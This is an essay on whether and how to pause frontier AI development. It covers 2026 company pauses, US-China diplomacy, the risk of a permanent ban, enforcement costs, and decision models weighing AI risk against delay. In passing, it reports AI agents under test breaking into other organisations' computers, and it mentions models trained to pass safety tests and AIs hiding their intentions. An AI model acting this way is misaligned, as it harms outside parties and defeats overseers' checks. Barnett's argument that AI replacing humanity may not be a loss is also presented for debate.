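In 2026 the leading AI companies began to say publicly that progress might need to slow down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI improves AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

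The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (Fortune, 2026). Scher and colleagues had claimed that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Both claims can be true, because a treaty could start with human inspectors while engineers worked on better tools, though no inspectorate exists yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their own work that summer, after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

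The Associated Press reported that OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved its next public release, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice. They are poor evidence that a ban would hold, because each company decided what to stop and when to restart, and its competitors were free to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a shared fear of moving too fast, combined with a belief that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone.

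AI companies could agree to pause together. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop the relevant work and notify the others, who would also pause. Such a pact would protect a careful company from losing ground to the other members, but not to a company that refused to join.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei went beyond company pauses and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Neither company could carry out the rest of the plan alone. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry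 didn't need a general slowdown.

### What governments agreed to

Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes both men and reports that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead.

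On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement that the companies would police themselves. Trump had said that week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

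His government had nevertheless restricted American companies a few months earlier. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. The restrictions limited access to finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Still, they show that the government can act quickly against its own companies when it sees a threat to national security.

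The United States and China opened a formal dialogue on AI in September. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, they agreed to notify each other directly of serious incidents and planned to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

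None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI anyone may build. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and that its laboratories needed to remain at the frontier to defend the country against Chinese models. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but he also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". By the reasoning above, a leader who believes AI is almost completely good has little reason to stop developing it. Some members of Congress support a ban, but they are far from a majority. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called that month for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

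Scher and colleagues expected a treaty to take several steps. In their sketch, the United States and China start with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, as in past arms control. They then tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits on training. By late November 2026 the two governments had taken some of the first steps but had announced no exchange of information about data centres or training runs.

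## Would a pause on AI become permanent?

Alexander's argument concerns a world that bans AI for generations, though no government has yet agreed to limit AI training. Few people in the 2023 debate wanted a ban that long, so the danger he described would mostly have to arise by accident, from a pause that nobody managed to end. Matthew Barnett's contribution to the debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, made the fullest case that this could happen.

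Barnett divided past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite legal bans. The first group includes the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the American halt to gain-of-function funding in 2014. The second includes human cloning, the editing of human embryos, and above-ground nuclear tests, which the nuclear powers suspended in 1958 and banned by treaty in 1963. He thought AI might well join the second group. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

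An eleven-year delay would count towards that estimate, but Alexander's slow dangers take generations. Barnett discussed a truly permanent ban separately and did not find it particularly plausible. His nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. The 1958 testing halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed and the United States followed. The 1963 treaty lasted partly because its members could still test underground.

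### Why a short pause might keep going

Barnett saw three ways an indefinite pause could happen. A government could pass an open-ended ban because voters fear AI as they fear cloning. It could regulate AI so strictly that building it stays legal but nobody succeeds in doing so, which he thought had happened to American nuclear power. Or it could announce a short pause and keep extending it.

His example of the third route is Germany, whose government responded to the Fukushima accident in March 2011 with a three-month nuclear moratorium and then decided to close every reactor. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and in 2010 Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures rather than cancelling them. The moratorium therefore returned the country to a policy that many voters already supported, which an AI pause would not do.

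Barnett nevertheless expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. If companies had to prove this before resuming, he doubted they could do it within decades, or perhaps centuries. He is right about strict proof, but regulators rarely ask for it. They approve a drug when trials suggest that its benefits outweigh its risks. But a trial of a superintelligence could itself be disastrous, so a regulator would have to judge from tests on weaker systems, and a cautious one might never be satisfied.

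Ending the pause could also be dangerous. If chips keep improving while training is paused, developers could suddenly train much more powerful models when the pause ends. Researchers call this an overhang. Nora Belrose calculated in *AI pause will likely backfire* that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. The longer a pause lasts, the more reason a government therefore has to extend it. People who want the pause for other reasons, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, would also press the government to keep it.

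### What enforcement would take

Barnett thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. Governments can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does.

Meanwhile, training keeps getting cheaper. Based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, Barnett thought 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, he thought ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase within a decade. He also cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued, together they would cancel the increase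 in only about two years.

Barnett's 10²⁴ figure depends on algorithms that nobody has found. Dozens of models had used at least that much compute by mid-2025, and none of them could do everything a person can. For now, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring large data centres, which is very different from monitoring everyone. But the difference shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that fit in a single rack. To keep the compute requirement from falling, governments would have to police research, including the exchange of ideas, which Barnett noted is ordinarily free speech.

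Belrose argued that a global government able to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, but left the details to Barnett and Quintin Pope. When a critic pressed her, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a worldwide pause worked, and the existential risk from misalignment at 1% to 2%. If she is right about tyranny, even someone who shares Alexander's 20% estimate of the risk from AI should oppose such a pause. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on her tyranny estimate, and she gave little evidence for it.

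A commenter on Barnett's essay thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because people and states would rather give up the pause than accept it. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Governments that already read their citizens' messages would find it easy to police a pause as well. But several autocracies that each watch their own researchers are not a world government, and they would have reason to cheat one another.

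Tyranny in a single country is easier to imagine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, with less democratic oversight and perhaps a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. This could happen without any global enforcement, and armed forces would probably demand the exemption.

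Barnett also feared that the damage from a police state would outlast the ban. People in eastern Germany are still more likely than those in the west to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. That is evidence that political culture persists, but not that tyranny does, since East Germans themselves brought down their police state in 1989.

### Can a ban be both impossible and permanent?

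Critics of a pause often say both that nobody can ban AI and that the world might ban it forever. Belrose addressed this tension by calling her opposition "disjunctive". She thinks a global pause that works is unlikely, and that it would do more harm than good if it happened. These objections are consistent, but the first weakens the second, because there is less reason to worry that a ban will last forever if it is hard to maintain.

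Barnett's reasons also conflict. A ban becomes more likely to fail each year as training gets cheaper. But he imagined people under a stable world government coming to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, which would make the ban less likely to end.

Suppose a ban starts with a 2% yearly chance of ending. If that chance doubles every ten years, the ban has about a 13% chance of lasting thirty years and almost no chance of lasting fifty. If it halves every ten years instead, the ban has about a 75% chance of never ending.

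Falling costs are probably the stronger force as long as chips and algorithms keep improving. A ban that only caps large training runs is therefore more likely to fail than to last for centuries. A ban that also restricts research on chips and algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would, removes much of the pressure from falling costs, which makes it both harder to cheat on and more likely to become permanent.

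A pause that eventually fails has its own dangers. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, by which point nobody could govern it. The world would then have waited decades and still face an uncontrolled transition.

### Bostrom's permafrost

A ban could also last because people no longer want to lift it. In an interview with UnHerd in November 2023, Bostrom worried that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, leading to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops it. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He said it would be tragic, because he believes all paths to a really great future lead through superintelligence.

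Bostrom also thought the order in which technologies arrive matters. If advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology come first, humanity has to survive both and then AI, whereas if AI comes first and goes well, it can help with the other two. A very long delay therefore exposes people to more separate dangers, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for a thousand years of waiting. He still wanted people to be somewhat more worried about AI than they were.

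Stigma can delay a technology for a long time, but it can also fade, as Italy's recent steps back towards nuclear power suggest. AI also has hundreds of millions of users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies. In 2026 the American president was promising not to slow AI down, so a permanent pause looked unlikely. However, a disaster could change public opinion quickly.

How a pause begins may affect how long it lasts. Bostrom (2026) thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that follows a mass movement against AI. This is a problem for campaigners, because governments may not agree to a serious pause without such a movement.

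### The case for a pause of decades

Rob Bensinger argued in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe. He expected that once such AI existed, they would have very little time to learn before it spread and caused human extinction. He therefore wanted governments to enforce a global pause of several decades so that researchers could solve alignment first. He thought the limits might have to tighten over time, because better algorithms could make even a model of GPT-4's size dangerous.

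Advocates of a pause plan to build AI later. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited length, but Bostrom observes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The fear of a permanent ban is therefore a poor objection to the advocates' aims, but a pause might still become permanent against their wishes, since other people will decide when it ends.

Bostrom compares leaders who keep postponing an AI launch to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but balks every time. When the launch date arrives, they may put it off, then do the same on the next date. This can happen even if no individual is inconsistent, because each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades if the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant country,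 or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

David Manheim wanted permanent rules that would block dangerous systems but allow any that developers could show to be safe. In the comments under Barnett's essay, he compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power plants. Barnett had no objection to such rules if somebody knew how to write them, but replied that a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends. Manheim's rules would differ little from a moratorium in practice if no developer could ever meet his standard.

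### Designing a pause that ends

A sunset date makes a law expire unless legislators vote to keep it. This can work. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But a date chosen in advance may arrive before anyone has made AI safe. Companies can also prepare for it. Manheim replied to Bensinger that if companies were confident a pause would last six months, they would keep building infrastructure and collecting training data.

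Bensinger answered that even if a two-year pause delayed AI by only six months, people would have six more months to persuade governments to act. Manheim doubted they could use the time this way, because a pause would also delay the evidence governments need. Without new models, officials would see fewer signs of danger, so when the pause expired they would have to either extend it without fresh evidence or accept a jump in capabilities.

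Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit gradually, but the computing developers could use per dollar would still grow faster than normal. On Belrose's figures, each dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. If developers caught up over the following decade, while hardware improved another 16-fold, the computing they could use per dollar would grow 256-fold in that decade, which is eight doublings instead of the usual four.

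A fixed end date suits a short pause better. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were about equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were close, they could suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would create little overhang, but it would not give researchers much extra time.

A pause could end when stated safety conditions are met instead of on a set date. The Statement on Superintelligence, for instance, requires broad scientific agreement and strong public support, but it doesn't specify how much of either is enough, so opponents of ending the pause could always claim that the conditions were unmet. Bostrom doubts that officials could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. Even if they could, developers could train their models to pass the named tests.

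The standard for ending a pause could be lower than proof that AI is safe. A reader of Barnett's essay thought a pause of decades would be worthwhile for even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. But lifting the pause at 80% confidence would leave the 20% risk that worries Alexander now. If alignment is impossible, as Elmore asked Alexander to consider, AI could never pass an accurate safety test, and a pause that depended on one would never end.

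Renewal votes require supporters of a pause to win approval again at regular intervals, but the votes can become a formality. Congress, for example, has renewed its bar on considering embryo-editing trials every year since 2015. Belrose feared instead that lifting the pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. In a treaty, a unanimity rule would let one government end the pause if the rule applied to renewal, or prolong it indefinitely if the rule applied to ending it.

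An exemption for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, would let people keep benefiting from AI. Smaller models would probably stay legal too, as most of the debaters in *Pause For Thought* expected. These exemptions would keep engineers in practice and remind the public what AI is good for, which would make the pause less likely to become permanent. But people would also give up less during the pause, which would make it easier to extend.

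The boundaries would be hard to police. Belrose expected companies to exploit loopholes, for example by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently. A narrow tool for designing proteins could still help someone make a weapon. Bensinger would not permanently exempt even safety research, because he expects some of the work that solves alignment to reveal how to make AI more capable.

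A company ahead of its rivals can also pause by using its lead to do safety work. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause is very unlikely to become permanent. But in his 2026 paper he judged that any company's lead was only a few months, far less than Bensinger thinks alignment will take.

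## How should the risk of building AI be weighed against the risk of never building it?

As Alexander noted, a 20% risk from AI and a 50% risk without it don't justify building AI as fast as possible, because governments could also pause and build it later. Building it after a pause can be less risky than building it now or never building it.

### A worked example

These numbers are only illustrative. Assume that a civilisation which builds AI and survives faces no further danger, and that without AI the 50% risk of ruin accumulates evenly over the century. Building now gives an 80% chance of surviving the century, and never building gives 50%. Now suppose a ten-year pause lets researchers halve the risk from AI, from 20% to 10%. The world has about a 93% chance of surviving the pause, or exp(−0.069), and then a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of AI, so its overall chance of surviving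 the century is about 84%.

The pause wins, but only by four percentage points, and it might never end. If it has a probability q of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban leaves a 50% chance of survival, the pause beats building now when

(1 − q) × 0.84 + q × 0.50 > 0.80

This holds only if q, the chance that a pause becomes permanent, is below about 12%. Someone who puts that chance at about 14% should prefer to build at once.

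That calculation treats all of Alexander's 50% as permanent ruin, although that figure includes decline like Venezuela's. If half of the 50% is recoverable, a comparison of permanent losses alone should use 25%.

| | All of the ruin is permanent | Half of it is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80% | 80% |
| Pause for ten years, then build | 84% | 87% |
| Never build | 50% | 75% |
| Highest acceptable chance that the pause becomes permanent | 12% | 60% |

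The answer therefore depends largely on whether "Venezuela" is permanent. If less than two fifths of the 50% is permanent, never building AI gives a better than 80% chance of surviving the century. A pause would then be better than building now, even if the pause were certain never to end.

Counting only the first century makes a permanent ban look better than it is, because the danger would continue afterward. If all the ruin is permanent, never building AI gives a 25% chance of surviving two centuries, and extending the count from one century to two lowers the acceptable value of q from 12% to 7%. If half the ruin is recoverable, the acceptable value falls from 60% to 24%.

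The pause also has to make AI safer. On Alexander's original numbers, ten years of waiting must cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 14% to break even. A thirty-year pause is much harder to justify, since the world would have only an 81% chance of getting through it. Even if researchers eliminated the risk from AI in that time, the odds would be barely better than the 80% chance from building now.

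Alexander's broader 2026 estimate, a 44% chance of existential catastrophe, instead favors a pause. If a ten-year pause halved that figure, the chance that humanity survives with its potential intact would rise from 56% to 73%, and the pause would be worth trying as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 74%. But alignment research alone probably wouldn't halve the risk, because part of the 44% comes from AIs that faithfully serve an abhorrent regime.

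### Bostrom's surgery

In February 2026 Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which addresses the narrower question of when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He took what philosophers call a person-affecting view, giving no weight to people not yet born, and left the interests of future generations for later work.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk of dying is small each day but accumulates until the patient dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

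His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Most of this startling result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

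Bostrom then allowed for waiting. In this model people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch, and at a much lower rate m₁ of about 0.07% afterwards. The risk from AI starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only eight months. If the risk halves every ten years, as in the worked example, the formula gives no delay. People in Bostrom's model die at more than three times the yearly rate at which civilisation dies in Alexander's, so waiting harms them much more.

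The results also depend on how people value their years. The table lists the best delays when safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
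| The same, and each extra year adds less than the one before | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. A short delay is enough if research is very fast. If research makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, and in the simplest timing model people should launch immediately even at a risk of 95%.

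But safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause at that stage ranges from zero to about 16 months. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach that stage, they should often hurry towards it and pause only once they get there, if at all, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

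He also modelled safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails. Developers who don't know how risky their system is should wait longer if it fails a test and launch sooner if it passes. The tests improve the odds, but in one of his scenarios, where the system already exists and its risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, developers following the best policy would still launch at an average risk of about 21%.

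People's interests also conflict. Someone aged 85 has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has more time to wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, because the sick and the poor tend to have fewer years left. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would be a reason to launch later. He stresses that this is not a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

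### What the patient wants

Many readers objected to the narrow focus of Bostrom's paper. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in a comment that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also thought the surgery analogy lets a social planner schedule the operation without consulting the patient. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He said he had isolated one element of a complicated problem, and that people could study the trade-offs without settling who should make the decision.

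Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. That seems true, but as Habryka pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

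Another commenter cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly, but that more people do when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

Even a little concern for future generations greatly lengthens the optimal delay in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. The case for haste therefore depends on people giving future generations almost no weight.

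Other readers thought the model needed more outcomes than death, ordinary life and very long life, because a superintelligence that obeyed a cruel ruler could make life worse than death. One reader suggested cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as a gamble on immortality that endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

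*Full speed ahead!* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose own thinking about AI owes a lot to Bostrom, was harsher. He expected people to cite Bostrom's paper in favour of rushing, while Bostrom could always reply that he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström also thought it elitist to analyse such a gamble without mentioning consent. His complaint about how people will use the paper doesn't show that the calculations are wrong, but it is a good reason not to quote the 97% figure without its assumptions.

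### Giving future generations full weight

If people who might live millions of years from now count as much as people alive today, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what is at stake. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on this view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

That estimate ignores the danger of waiting. If future generations count fully, deaths from ageing during a pause matter comparatively little, but an engineered pandemic could still wipe out humanity before the pause ends. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the danger of waiting with the danger of launching AI. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of surviving the launch by the same proportion that a year of waiting would lower the chance of reaching it. At a 20%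 risk from AI and Alexander's annual hazard rate of 0.69%, one more year is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.55 percentage points.

The next table applies this rule to an AI risk that starts at 20% and halves every ten years. It assumes the pause ends on time and the world is safe after a successful launch. The top row uses Bostrom's formula for life expectancy instead.

| What counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Best delay | Risk from AI at launch |
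|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 2.5% | None | 20% |
| Survival of civilisation, if all of Alexander's 50% is permanent | 0.69% | 11 years | 9% |
| The same, if half of the 50% is recoverable | 0.29% | 23 years | 4% |
| The same, if Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is the only danger | 0.03% | 54 years | 0.5% |

People who give future generations full weight can therefore disagree about whether to wait one decade or five, depending on how dangerous they think the world is without AI. None of the rows supports never building it, because all of them are based on the assumption that research keeps making AI safer. If alignment is impossible, waiting doesn't reduce the 20% risk, and the choice is between taking that risk and living with the other dangers indefinitely.

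Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept even higher risks, since they want the benefits within their own lifetimes. Spreading safety techniques might then backfire, because a leader who would refuse to launch at a 60% risk might go ahead if the techniques lowered it to 30%.

### Jones on growth

Charles Jones, the economist whose model of a shrinking population appeared earlier, has also studied how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his 2024 paper, which Bostrom summarises, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone in any given year.

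Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra income is worth more than the lives at risk. If people value a year of life at v times a year's consumption, they should continue while

10% > 1% × v

and stop when v reaches 10. Suppose that v starts at 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then incomes have grown 55-fold, but there was a one-in-three chance that everyone would die along the way. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster, so that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, society should stop after four and a half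 years, having run a total risk of about 4%.

The acceptable risk thus ranges from 4% to 33% depending on one assumption about human preferences, which nobody can measure precisely at such high incomes. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI makes them live longer. Extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra possessions do, which helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. But Jones's example assumes that society is safe once it switches the AI off, while Alexander assumes that a world without AI remains in danger.

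### Staking everything

Earlier in 2023, Alexander had made an argument about gambling that is in tension with his later remark on flipping the gameboard. He thought that technology in general is a great bet, and that people had been far too cautious about technologies such as nuclear power, whose failures are limited. But he also argued that a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, however good, and that building something that could destroy the world would be such a bet.

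He drew on the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake in a series of bets. If a bet doubles the stake with probability w and loses it otherwise, the rule is to bet a fraction 2w − 1 of one's money. With an 80% chance of winning, that is 60% each time. Betting everything each time maximises the average result, but a gambler who does so ten times in a row has an 89% chance of going broke. The average is still a 110-fold gain, because the other 11% end up with 1,024 times what they started with.

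This is a sound warning against repeated gambles, but it can't settle whether to build AI. The rule assumes that a gambler can keep some money safe, but on Alexander's own numbers, a civilisation that refuses the bet loses half its chance of survival every century. Taken literally, the rule also treats any chance of total loss as infinitely bad, so it can't rank two options that both carry one. Readers also pointed out that AI research isn't a single bet. Developers can make a small advance, see what happens and decide whether to continue, which is closer to what the rule recommends, provided that the early failures are survivable.

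In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) paid more attention to the danger of refusing to build AI. Most people wouldn't play Russian roulette for a million dollars, but someone who was poor and seriously ill might. Baum thought a civilisation in desperate circumstances might gamble on a risky technology for the same reason. In his example, AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it.

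If those were the only options, launching would give the better odds. But Baum pointed out that people can also make their circumstances less desperate, for example by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or helping the world's poor, which makes the gamble less tempting. In the worked example where all ruin is permanent, halving the yearly danger from other causes would raise the survival odds of the pause from 84% to 87%, and the acceptable chance of the pause becoming permanent from 12% to 43%. Masks, germicidal lamps and disease surveillance would protect people from pandemics, so they would also make a pause on AI safer.

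### Who may take the risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects to the way AI companies are taking this gamble. He imagines a taxi driver with a family in the back seat who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it also endangers eight billion people, and unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the people they put at risk.

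The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. He sets his own at 2%, partly because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The risks are probably not independent, since many models would share the same flaws and safeguards, but a limit makes sense only if it covers AI development as a whole.

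Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than critics having to show that it is large. He doesn't demand everyone's consent, because that would give each person a veto over any large project. He later suggested that approval from a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable requirement, though no existing institution could hold such a vote.

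Consent is also a problem for a ban. Sick people who might have lived to see a cure didn't agree to wait, and neither will the future victims of a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Most moral traditions treat killing people as worse than failing to rescue them, which supports putting the burden of proof on AI companies. That distinction weakens as the danger of waiting grows, because a government that enforces a ban is also choosing to expose people to that danger.

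### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett disputes the assumption, common to all these calculations, that the death of humanity would be the loss of everything. He argues that an asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to build a future, but AIs that replaced humans could carry on a civilisation, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. He thinks the usual case for delay therefore rests on a preference for the human species that an impartial utilitarian wouldn't share. He compares human extinction to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.

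Barnett agrees that such an extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But he argues that if it would mainly harm them, delay would also mainly harm them, since AI might cure their diseases. Like Bostrom, he thinks people alive today have good reason to want AI soon unless the risk is high.

One objection is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody in their civilisation could enjoy it. Another is that they might not care about anything people value. Barnett replies that nobody has good evidence either way, so there is no reason to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. The comparison with generations is weaker, because parents usually raise their children and pass on much of what they care about, and children don't normally kill their parents.

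His claim greatly affects the arithmetic. If a future run by AI successors were worth half as much, on average, as a human one, the ten-year pause would no longer help in the worked example where all ruin is permanent. Building now would give 90% of the value of a safe human future, and pausing would give 89%. But uncertainty about AI minds is a reason to wait if researchers can learn more about them in the meantime, because nobody could reverse the replacement of humanity after discovering that its successors felt nothing.
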